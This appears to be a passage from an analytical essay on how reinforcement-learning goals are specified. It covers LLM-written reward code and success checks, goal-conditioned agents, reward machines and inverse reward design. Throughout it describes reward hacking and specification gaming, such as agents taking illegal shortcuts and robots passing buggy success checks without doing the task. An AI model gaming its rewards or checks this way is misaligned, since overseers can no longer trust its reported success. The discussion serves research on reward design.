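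The written task was to run forward as fast as possible, so the slower runner did worse on it, and presumably on $F$ too, but people still liked it more. A defender of the view can reply that the 20 people's vote should have been the test. That is a legitimate choice of $F$, since a vote assigns a score to a policy just as a program does, but it would take a lot of people's time in a search that tries 400 rewards.

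In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma (a different Ma), Subramanian and colleagues (2025) assume that nobody can query $F$ during the search. They write that $F$ sometimes exists only "in the mind of a user", who works out what they want by watching the agents. They asked for a racing agent that wins while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, a language model writes ten reward programs and the system trains agents on five of them. A second model compares the five agents in pairs, using video and recorded driving data, and a person comments on the winner. These comments go into the prompt for the next round.

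A filter picks the five programs before any training takes place. It runs each program on recordings of earlier agents and checks whether the drive that the second model preferred also gets the higher average reward. A program that agrees with $P$ out of $n$ such preferences scores

$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}.$$

Full agreement gives 1, full disagreement gives −1, and a program that assigns rewards at random scores about 0. Agreement with eight preferences out of ten gives 0.6. This is an easy way to turn judgements about behaviour into a test of reward code, but it needs many judgements. The filter needed about 100 preferences to predict results comfortably better than chance, but each run collected only ten per round for at most four rounds. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

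The second model was a fairly good substitute for human judges. It agreed with people who knew the game on 74.14% of pairs, while those people agreed with one another on 78.54%. When it had only the video, as the people did, its agreement with them fell to 62.96%, so it relied heavily on the recorded numbers.

Language models could pick the better of two agents about as well as people could, but replacing the person's comments with a model's worked much less well. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues counted an agent as valid if it stayed within limits on collisions and time spent off the track. All ten runs with human comments ended in a valid agent, compared with three of the ten with model comments. The same model ranked the agents in both versions, so the difference came from the comments.

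Earlier work on racing had used collision time to assess sportsmanship. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues added a limit on time off the track after noticing that some agents gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. If the test were the goal, those agents would have done nothing wrong until the researchers changed the test.

Another difficulty is that several reasonable tests can disagree about the same policy. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) studies requests for a particular way of moving, such as a trot. A four-legged robot can earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones, which is not a trot. *ROOT* defines the target as a person's judgement of how far the movement departs from the request. It treats this judgement as unavailable during the search and uses feedback from a model that watches video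 instead.

After the search, the researchers compared the policies in three ways. A program measured coordination from the simulator's data, a panel of video models rated the movement out of 5, and people chose between pairs of videos. For a sideways crab-like crawl, a policy from an older method called Text2Reward had the right foot contacts 65.2% of the time but scored only 2.72 with the panel. ROOT's policy had the right contacts 47.7% of the time but scored 4.44, and people preferred it to the older methods' policies taken together. For trotting, a policy from another method scored 0% on the simulator's measure but 3.94 with the panel. Any of the three could be the test of whether training worked. The reward design problem takes this test, $F$, as given, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

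### Models that write the test

When no test exists, a language model can write one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, which keeps the general plan of Eureka's loop but has no human-written $F$. A model reads a description of the robot and the task, reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a measurement and writes code that ranks policies by it. It does this three times, and a vote among the three resulting programs decides which reward is best in each round.

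Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best reward was comparable to or better than Eureka's best. On a cabinet-opening task, a robot trained on LEARN-Opt's best reward had the drawer open for 52% of the time steps, compared with 26% for Eureka's best and 36% for the simulator's original reward. But averaged over the ten runs, both systems did worse than the original reward on every task.

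"Best" here means best by measurements that Cardenoso and Caarls wrote, which they had also given to Eureka as its $F$. They used the same measurements to check how often the voting programs chose the right reward, and to justify having three voters. A user without human-written measurements would have ten rewards of very uneven quality and only the model's own tests for choosing among them. In a further experiment, Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt their measurements during the search. On the task of making a four-legged "ant" run, this raised the average speed across runs from 5.30 to 7.01, almost equal to the original reward's 7.04. The model-written tests were usable, but on this task they were clearly worse than the human-written ones.

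In LEARN-Opt, people still write the task description. In OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues supply only three short descriptions to start from, and a language model then invents new tasks for a simulated wheeled robot. Its prompt lists similar tasks from an archive, marked as learned or failed, and instructs it to propose a new one that the robot could plausibly learn. Another model call turns the new description into the environment code and the success check, a function named `get_success`. A further call compares the task with earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. The robot starts training only after this comparison.

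After training, `get_success` checks whether the robot has done the task. If it has, the task goes into the archive, and its policy can later be the starting point for training on a similar task. If it hasn't, the task goes back to the model that wrote the environment, and the model may change the reward or simplify the world before the robot trains again. After a set number of failures, the task enters the archive as a failed one. Failures also affect later requests. In one run, the robot could not learn to push a box across a moving platform, and later tasks about crossing platforms no longer involved pushing anything.

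In OMNI-EPIC, language models produce the request, the world, the reward and the test. If the goal is whatever test decides success afterwards, the goal of each OMNI-EPIC task is its `get_success` function. Faldor and colleagues compared these functions' verdicts with the judgements of 50 participants and found that they agreed 72.7% of the time.

That leaves more than a quarter of the judgements in dispute, and the figure doesn't show whether the check was usually too lenient or too strict. The agreement rate also depends on how often the robot succeeds. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot passed 16 tasks and failed six. If people judged 16 out of 22 attempts to be successes, a function that always returned "success" would also agree with them 72.7% of the time. This vote count is hypothetical, but the example shows that a check can reach this agreement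 rate while providing almost no information.

### A check that gives no reward

Faldor and colleagues argue that the check, `get_success`, is less susceptible to reward hacking than the reward because it does not affect how the agent learns. The reasoning is that an agent finds a loophole in a program when training keeps strengthening behaviour that scores well on that program. Nothing in training strengthens behaviour that scores well on `get_success`, so the agent should find its loopholes only by accident.

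This view is right within a single training run. If a reward meant for running forward instead rewarded a robot for moving its joints rhythmically while standing still, the robot might well learn to do that. A check of the robot's position alone would detect the failure. But this protection depends on the check and the reward having different flaws, and in OMNI-EPIC the same model writes both programs from the same description.

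In one example from the published code, the robot's task is to push a cube into a target zone. The reward code has a variable named for the distance from the cube to the zone, but the function that sets it measures the distance from the *robot* to the zone. The robot therefore receives reward for driving into the zone itself, with a bonus for every step it spends there. `get_success` calls the same function, so a robot that parks in the zone and leaves the cube on the other side of the arena would pass.

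The code for the preceding task, which is nearly identical, measures the right distance. But the task description requires the whole cube to be inside the zone, while the code checks only whether its centre is inside, so a cube that sticks out over the edge can pass.

In another task, the robot has to clear a building site by putting bricks, metal and wood into the correct bins. The check is hardly separate from the reward function, because it reads a list of placed pieces that the reward function fills in. Any loophole in how the reward function fills in that list is therefore also a loophole in the check. The reward function marks a piece as picked up once the robot has touched it, and as placed once the piece then touches its bin. A brick nudged against the outside of its bin counts as placed, and still counts if it rolls away.

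The mouse example shows how mistakes shared by the reward and the success check affect the archive. Suppose a generator writes 100 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and in ten of them the code rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task, so ten mice learn to run to the corner. If all ten success checks test whether the mouse reached the cheese, all ten mice fail and the mazes go back for repair. If eight of the checks contain the same mistake as the reward, eight of the mice pass, and their policies can become starting points for later mice.

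The check thus still influences what agents learn, one step later, because it determines which policies OMNI-EPIC reuses, which tasks serve as models for new ones, and which environments a language model rewrites. Repeated rewriting also gives a lenient check more chances to appear. Suppose that the robot cannot do a certain task, and that each new version of the environment has a 10% chance of coming with a check that the robot passes anyway. Over five independent versions, the chance of at least one false pass is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. This can happen even if the robot learns nothing about the check, because the system keeps trying until the check returns "success".

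Eureka applies the same kind of pressure when it picks the best of hundreds of rewards by $F$. However, people wrote $F$ beforehand, and no model rewrites it during the search. Flaws in $F$ can still affect the result, but $F$ does not become more lenient when a task is difficult. The argument of Faldor and colleagues would be much stronger for a check that someone wrote independently of the reward and did not change afterwards.

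### When the reward and the test are the same score

Faldor and colleagues also tried judging success with a model that was shown pictures of the robot's behaviour, but they found the models of the time too inaccurate and used code instead. By late 2025, Google DeepMind was training an agent on such judgements. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent, built on the company's Gemini model, that plays 3D video games from the images on the screen. For practice in a game the agent has never seen, one Gemini model sets tasks and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent did the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success, and the agent trains on the scored attempts.

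In this design, the same model supplies both the reward and the judgment of whether the agent succeeded, so there is no longer a separate test kept out of the agent's training. People had some influence on the score beforehand, since the team adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game, with a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it succeeded on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The model that supplied the reward also scored all of these results. Training on a score should raise it, whether the agent is getting better at the game or just getting higher scores without playing better. The team describes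 skills that the agent didn't have before, such as putting out the campfire, so at least part of the gain was real, but the comparison with people is harder to interpret.

A second experiment in ASKA offers better evidence. This time Gemini also chose the tasks, concentrating on the agent's weak skills. The team then gave the trained agent instructions by hand and recorded how far it got through the game's sequence of technologies. It got much further than it had before practice, and it built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules, rather than Gemini's assessment of a video, determine whether a player has built a shelter. The view relies on this sort of test, one that played no part in training and that people chose because they cared about the result.

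Such a test isn't always available. The team also let the agent practise in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network that produces an interactive scene from a description. Practice in city scenes improved scores on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved scores on most tasks in natural scenes that the agent had not practised in. These worlds have no sequence of technologies to work through, and the reported gains are again measured by the scoring model.

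Even hand-written tests get revised. For its regular evaluations, the SIMA Team writes programs that detect success from on-screen text in the game, among other things. The earlier programs counted a task as done when the text first appeared. The newer ones often require the text to stay for several seconds, and some tasks also limit how much the agent may do afterwards. This favours agents that stop because they have finished over agents that trigger the text in passing. The team says it wanted the programs to match "our expectations of task success".

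The view does not obviously account for those expectations. Its defenders could say that the goal is the final test, which people would settle on after watching enough agents and closing every loophole. But nobody has that test when training begins, and in a system like OMNI-EPIC no person revises the checks as tasks accumulate. People would have to infer the goal from the imperfect programs that exist. Inverse reward design takes a similar approach, treating a written reward as evidence about an unwritten goal.

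## The view that the goal is the specification the agent is shown

In the cheese mazes, nobody tells the mouse what to look for. Suppose instead that every maze comes with a card the mouse can read, marked "cheese" or "corner", and that the reward code rewards the mouse for reaching whichever place the card names. Two mazes with the same walls but different reward code no longer conflict, because they are separate tasks and a mouse that reads the card can do both.

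On this view, the intended goal is to carry out whatever specification the agent sees, so the levels need not share a single underlying objective. Training on a wide range of objectives is how the agent learns to do this. The range is necessary because a mouse that has only seen cards marked "cheese" can succeed without reading them.

The view also lets us distinguish a new task from a faulty reward, which the formal model could not do. A program defines a new task if it rewards what the card names and has a bug if it rewards something else, so we can identify a bug without finding a goal behind all the levels. The view seems to fit language-model agents well, because the environments that laboratories buy consist of a prompt and a grader, and the model reads the prompt before it acts.

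A policy that takes a goal $g$ as an input along with its observations, as this mouse's policy does, is *goal-conditioned*.

### XLand: goals as logical formulas

DeepMind trained agents of this kind before language models wrote reward code. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a large family of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, coloured floors, other players and movable objects such as purple spheres and black pyramids.

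Goals in XLand consist of *predicates*, which are statements about the current state that are either true or false. One predicate is true when a purple sphere is near an opponent, for instance. There are about 200 of them. A goal joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or". An example is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

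$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if any option is satisfied. The agent earns this reward at each of the 900 time steps in an episode. With three options of three predicates each, there are more than $10^{18}$ different goals.

The agent sees the world from its player's position and reads its goal, but it does not see its reward, so it has to work out from the picture whether it has succeeded. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 80% balanced accuracy, whether the agent was in a rewarding state.

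They also tested whether the agent follows the goal it is shown. In 500 simple tasks, they lengthened the episode and replaced the goal a third of the way through, which had never happened in training. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory they had wiped when the goal changed. An agent that settled on a goal at the start of an episode, or guessed it from the surroundings, should have done worse. This is good evidence that the agent was reading its goal, at least when the goal was a single predicate.

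### Comparing scores across tasks

Differences in reward scale complicate training on many objectives and also make progress hard to measure. In XLand, an agent that starts beside a purple sphere and only has to stay near it can earn a reward of nearly 900, while another task might require so much searching and carrying that no agent could earn more than 300.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable one. They don't know the optimal policy, so they build a set of agents for each game and use the score of their best mixture. The mixture is a Nash equilibrium, since other players may be working against the agent. When a later agent beats the mixture, the estimate goes up.

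An average of these normalized scores could still hide complete failure on a minority of tasks. Stooke and colleagues instead report the score at every percentile from 0 to 50, starting with the tasks the agent does worst on. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well at every percentile and better at one or more. Some pairs of agents therefore cannot be ranked, which is reasonable if no single objective covers all the tasks.

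The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, and the remaining tasks were impossible for people too. Its normalized score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median, so on a typical task it beat the agents that had set the standard. Normalization corrects for how much reward is available, but not for mistakes in the reward. If a program rewarded the wrong behavior, the agents best at that behavior would set the standard.

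### Reward machines

An XLand goal depends only on the present state, so it cannot express "fetch the coffee, then deliver it". Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, developed a format that can. They point out that learning algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box, even though someone had to program it. An agent that could see the program might learn faster.

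A *reward machine* is a small diagram of states and arrows that keeps track of progress through a task. It has a finite set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, and usually some terminal states $F$. Its inputs are *propositions*, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A separate program, the *labelling function* $L$, takes each step in the environment and returns the set $\sigma_t$ of propositions that are now true. In the simple version, one rule gives the machine's next state and another gives the reward:

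$$\sigma_t = L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t).$$

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in $u_0$. An arrow labelled "coffee" leads to $u_1$, and an arrow labelled "office, and no decoration" leads from $u_1$ to the end, with a reward of 1. From both states, an arrow labelled "decoration" leads to the end with no reward.

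Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 if the machine is in $u_1$ and 0 if it is still in $u_0$. To predict this reward, an agent must see the machine's state as well as its own position. Using the pair $(s, u)$ as the state makes a history-dependent reward depend only on the present, as attaching the reward program to the environment's state does.

### ATLAS: choosing tasks and levels together

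ATLAS, a system by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, combines reward machines with regret-based training. Here $\theta$ contains both a level and a task. Each level is a grid of one, two, four or six rooms with balls, squares, keys and doors of various colours. Some doors are locked, and the agent sees only a five-by-five area in front of it.

The tasks are reward machines that use 889 propositions about what the agent is facing, what it is carrying and which objects are next to each other. The machine for "go to a ball, then go to a red square" is a row of three circles joined by two arrows. The first arrow is labeled "in front of a ball" and the second "in front of a red square". The agent earns 1 only when the machine reaches the third circle. In the main experiments, all the training tasks were chains like this one, with one to five arrows.

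A graph neural network turns each circle in the diagram into a list of numbers for the policy. The network passes information backwards along the arrows five times, from later circles to earlier ones, so the numbers for the first circle can reflect the last step of a five-step task. At each moment, the policy receives the numbers for the machine's current state, the agent's view of the grid, and a memory of the episode so far.

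ATLAS generates random pairs of tasks and levels, stores those with high estimated regret and trains only on the stored pairs. A second version also edits stored pairs, making seven to ten random changes at a time, such as moving a ball, adding a room or adding a step to the task. The comparison method trains on unfiltered random pairs.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested the agents on 150 problems they had designed by hand. Some scatter the objects across distant rooms or surround the right object with distractors. Others leave out a necessary step, such as picking up the key to a locked door. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of these problems, but both regret-based versions did far better.

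The main reason is that only 2.7% of the random pairs could be solved. A task might require a yellow ball in a level that has none, and longer tasks are more likely to require something missing. In the fullest six-room levels, 30.9% of one-step tasks were solvable, but only 0.6% of five-step tasks were. An impossible pair has a regret of zero, so ATLAS ignores it, while random training wastes nearly all its time on such pairs.

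A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers restricted each task to objects present in its level, the share of solvable pairs rose to 83.4%, and random training did about as well as the regret-based methods, with a solve rate of around 92% on the hand-designed problems. ATLAS is therefore strong evidence that regret can find workable combinations of task and level, but weaker evidence that it helps when a language model writes both from one description, since such a model should less often write a task that requires an object missing from the level.

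### Agents that read only the next step

An agent shown the whole specification may not use all of it. One of the hand-designed problems requires the agent to face a square. One square is behind a locked blue door, but unlocking that door makes the problem unsolvable, so the agent has to find another. An agent that considers only the current step may unlock the door.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested for this by reducing the graph network from five rounds of message passing to one, so each state's numbers reflected only its immediate neighbours. Performance hardly changed, so they infer that the full agent had also "converged to a myopic strategy", even though it had access to the rest of the diagram.

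The results for individual problems fit this interpretation. On two problems labelled "never unlock", the regret-based agents succeeded between 14% and 46% of the time. In the smaller of the two levels, the same agents succeeded at least 98% of the time on three other tasks, so they could evidently navigate it. If the label means what it seems to mean, they had trouble leaving a door locked for the sake of a later step.

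"Do the next step" is a proxy goal for "do the whole task". The two goals lead to the same behaviour unless doing one step carelessly spoils a later one. Here the proxy comes from the specification itself, so making the specification clearer would not remove it. Training needs levels in which looking ahead matters. ATLAS generated some, but apparently not enough to change how the agent interpreted its tasks.

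Stooke and colleagues found something similar in XLand. The network's activity contained accurate information about the option the agent was pursuing, but they could not find the truth values of all the predicates in its goal. This is less worrying, because an agent that needs to satisfy only one option can safely neglect the others. The agent could also still act on the other options. In one episode, it was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view, and it switched to the option of putting the pyramid beside the sphere.

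### When the text and the code differ

In ATLAS, the diagram that the agent reads is the same machine that determines its reward. When the goal is written in natural language, the text and the reward code are usually separate. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and an English instruction for each of the machine's states. A second model critiques the result, and a person may also check it. During training, the policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, while the Python code determines when the machine changes state and gives reward.

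The agent does use the text. When one agent had to learn up to ten tasks at once, it did well only if it had both the machine's rewards and the encoded instructions. Without further training, it also solved a new task made up of familiar instructions.

But suppose the instruction is "pick up the blue key" and the Python code checks only whether the agent is carrying a key of any colour. In rooms where the only key is blue, the mistake makes no difference. In a room where a red key is closer, the agent gets the reward sooner by taking the red one. Creus Castanyer and colleagues want the encodings of "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" to be close together so that skills transfer between the two tasks. This could also make it easier for an agent to learn to ignore the colour.

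In the invented example of the mouse with the card, the cheese is always away from the corner. Such a mismatch occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mazes, where the code rewards the mouse for reaching the place that the card does not name. A mouse that always follows the card gets an average reward of $1 - \varepsilon$. If nothing visible distinguishes the faulty mazes and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, no policy can do better, so training favors following the card.

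Suppose the generator makes this mistake in every maze with red walls and in no others. A mouse that does the opposite of the card in red mazes earns 1 in every maze. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the obedient mouse earns 0.95 on average, so training favours the disobedient one. Given the same observations, training on the code's reward can never favour following the specification over the policy that scores best under the code, because the code supplies all the reward.

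When every program matches its card, doing what the specification says and doing what the scorer rewards lead to the same action in every maze, so high scores can't show which goal an agent has learned. Mazes where the two goals lead to different actions could show it, but only if someone judges the agent by the card and not by its reward. Training on those mazes with the faulty code would teach the agent to follow the scorer.

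Stooke and colleagues once deliberately used a reward that differed from the displayed goal. To encourage exploration, they trained their first two generations of agents with the reward $|r_t - r_{t-1}|$, which is 1 when the goal becomes true and 1 again when it becomes false. They describe making the goal false as a new goal, the negation of the first. If the display still showed the original goal at that point, the agent was rewarded for undoing it.

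These agents got some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but their normalized score at the 10th percentile was only 23%. Later generations trained on the plain reward and quickly overtook them. So a reward that departs from the specification can be a useful training aid, as long as later training rewards meeting the specification.

### What formal languages settle

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) lists several advantages of formal task languages over English. Software can build the reward function directly from the specification, the syntax makes the task's structure explicit, and every expression has a defined meaning. If the agent reads the same specification that the software uses to compute the reward, there is no separate task description for the reward code to contradict.

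A formal language also makes explicit some details that English leaves open. In "Bring the coffee without breaking any decorations", it is unclear whether a decoration broken on the way *to* the coffee counts. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine it does, because the starting state also has a "decoration" arrow.

This precision limits what people can request. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can count to three by using a state for each count, but it cannot keep a count with no upper limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines as equal in expressiveness to regular expressions and less expressive than linear temporal logic (LTL), a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". LTL can state conditions on a run that never ends. According to *Skill Machines* (2022), software can convert some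 fragments of LTL, including the version for finite runs, into reward machines.

| Form of specification | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| XLand goal | Any combination of the available predicates at one moment | "First the ball, then the square" |
| Reward machine | Sequences, branches and loops that need a fixed amount of memory | "Deliver as many letters as coffees", with no limit on the number |
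| LTL | "From some point on, never break a decoration again" | The same unlimited comparison of totals |

The general version of the reward machine avoids some of these limits by letting each state hold an arbitrary reward function of the latest step. A single state can then express any ordinary reward function, but the agent cannot learn from a diagram of that state what the code inside it rewards.

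Vocabulary is a further limit, because such languages start from a predefined set of propositions, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) explains. A designer who wanted a racing agent to show good sportsmanship could add a proposition called "good sportsmanship", but someone would still have to write a program to decide when it is true. The formal language gives "and", "then" and "never" precise meanings, but the meaning of the individual terms depends on the labelling function.

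Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) show in *RM-VLM* how much can depend on the labelling function. They had a language model translate requests into reward machines, and in 114 of 120 runs the result behaved exactly like an expert's machine. The other six runs produced malformed machines, which should at least be easy to detect. A model that looks at images then served as the labelling function.

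In one task, a robot had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time when trained with the image model's labels and 97% with correct ones. Both versions used the expert's machine, so the difference came from the labels. The image model was worst at recognising a closed drawer or window. A correct machine cannot make up for such errors, and they are hard to see by inspecting it. On the other eleven tasks, the model's labels did about as well as the correct ones.

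### Following a badly chosen specification

A specification can also match its scorer perfectly and still differ from what its author wanted. In "Stop Rolling", a hand-written XLand task, the agent earns reward whenever a purple sphere is neither touching the red floor at the bottom of a slope nor held by the agent. Stooke and colleagues report that their fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it was briefly in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and tried to block it with its body, and often trapped it against a wall.

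The task's name suggests that its designers wanted something like the second behaviour. But the agents saw the predicates, not the name, and a falling sphere satisfies them. On the view that the goal is the specification, both agents pursued the right goal, and the fifth-generation agent was better at it.

A defender can fairly reply that the designers should have written a better formula, but this means conceding that the designers wanted something the formula failed to capture. The reply is also less helpful when a language model writes the specification, as in OMNI-EPIC, because the model may have misinterpreted what people wanted. Even if the reward code matched that specification exactly, an agent that followed it perfectly would then be acting on the model's mistake.

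## The view that the goal is hidden and reward code is evidence of it

The designers of the "Stop Rolling" task wanted something that their formula did not capture. On another view, the intended goal is what they wanted, and any program or text that people write is only evidence of it. Each piece of evidence is reliable only for the environments its author had in mind. For example, reward code written for mazes with the cheese in the corner is poor evidence of what its author wants in other mazes.

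This view explains why people revise their tests after watching agents pass them. It also makes it less puzzling when one reward program rewards the cheese and another rewards the corner. The two programs are conflicting evidence about a single goal, and probability theory has rules for combining such evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a written reward function as one kind of feedback, alongside reward, punishment and switching the robot off. In each case a person chooses from a set of options, and a robot can infer from the choice what the person wants.

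Inferring the goal from reward code requires a model of how an author with a given goal comes to write a given program. Researchers built these models for human authors, and a language model may make different mistakes.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and checks that it works on terrain of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so the robot drives into it.

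The reward design problem is to find the reward that produces the best behaviour. The method inverts this problem by starting from the reward that Alice wrote and inferring which goals would have led her to write it. It assumes that her reward probably produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true standards.

To state this exactly, let $\xi$ be a trajectory, meaning everything the robot does in an episode, and let $\phi(\xi)$ be a list of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. A reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$ for a training world $\tilde M$, while the weights that express what she wants are $w^*$. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

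$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ describes how the robot behaves in the training world when it follows the written reward. The expectation is the average true reward of that behaviour. The number $\beta$ represents Alice's skill. At $\beta = 0$ she picks a reward at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks one of the best.

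Bayes' rule then turns the formula around. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features that the written reward produces in training, the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it saw Alice's reward. The numerator is large if the training behaviour would be good under $w$. The denominator $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same quantity for every reward that Alice could have written. It prevents the robot from favouring a goal under which every behaviour would score well, since Alice's choice of reward is no evidence for such a goal.

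The training world contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero whatever the robot does there. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the robot's belief about lava does not change. A zero beside "lava" in Alice's code is not evidence that she is indifferent to it. The method's main attraction is that the robot becomes confident about dirt and grass but remains uncertain about lava.

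Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ takes a lot of computation, because working out how the robot would behave under each possible reward means solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of rewards. The second treats the training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and uses an existing method to infer her goal from those demonstrations.

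### Planning under uncertainty about the goal

The robot still has to decide how to act under its uncertainty. Maximising the average reward over all the possible goals is the same as planning with the average weights. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero, so the robot drives into it just as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights $w_i$ and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

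$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Choosing the worst weights separately at each time step is more pessimistic than choosing them once for the whole trajectory, and it worked better. With a single choice, one sampled set of weights has to contain a bad value for every kind of terrain, which is rare when few sets are sampled. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which plan looks safest. The best reference point in the tests was the average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on that behaviour.

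"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in "Lavaland", a grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took its reward literally touched lava in more runs than one that inferred the goal and planned cautiously. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot preferred the target that both sensors identified.

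Harder versions replaced the terrain labels with 50-number sensor readings. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of the readings. When she based her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

These are small worlds, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this caution, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a milder form of caution. It lowers an action's score as disagreement among simulated annotators grows, and a coefficient sets the strength of this penalty.

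### One reward for each environment

Unlike Alice, who writes one reward, a generator writes a new one for every level. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) studied people who also write a separate reward for each environment. This approach was meant to make reward design less frustrating, because a designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another.

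Their method, independent reward design, treats the rewards as separate clues to one true reward and multiplies the likelihoods together. For $N$ environments,

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

Each pair $(\tilde M_i, \tilde w_i)$ is a world with its own reward, like a level $(d, r)$. The formula adds a single goal behind all the levels, which the formal model lacked.

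Ratner and colleagues asked 30 people to set reward weights with sliders for five grid worlds, and 60 people to set them for a robot arm that had to move past a vase and a person. Everyone tried both writing a separate reward for each environment and writing a single reward for all of them. On average, people took 51.4% less time when they wrote separate rewards, and rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. Those rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Some of this improvement could have come from the inference used to combine the separate rewards, but the single rewards still led to significantly more regret when Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to them.

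In follow-up studies, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two or all five, it did about as well as writing a single reward. People could quickly write rewards for environments in which many different rewards produce the right path, but the reward inferred from them did worse in other environments. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are extreme cases of such environments.

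Unlike a generator, the participants could not misunderstand the task, because the researchers showed them the correct path and asked them to reproduce it. Their mistakes were mostly in adjusting the sliders, and there is no obvious reason for such a mistake in one grid world to recur in the next.

### Asking the designer

A designer's choice of reward shows which behaviour she considers best in training, but little about how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She adjusts its reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and nothing in the training set exposes the omission.

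The system offers Alice a choice between two deliberately incomplete rewards. Under the first, an agent would buy a $6 overnight flight, and under the second, an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the system learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. It chooses each question based on how much information it expects from the answer. A question is useful if the system cannot predict the answer but Alice can give it reliably because she knows what she wants.

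In a test with randomly chosen questions, small sets of options led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further. But the "designers" were simulated, and their mistakes followed the likelihood formula exactly, so real people might be harder to learn from.

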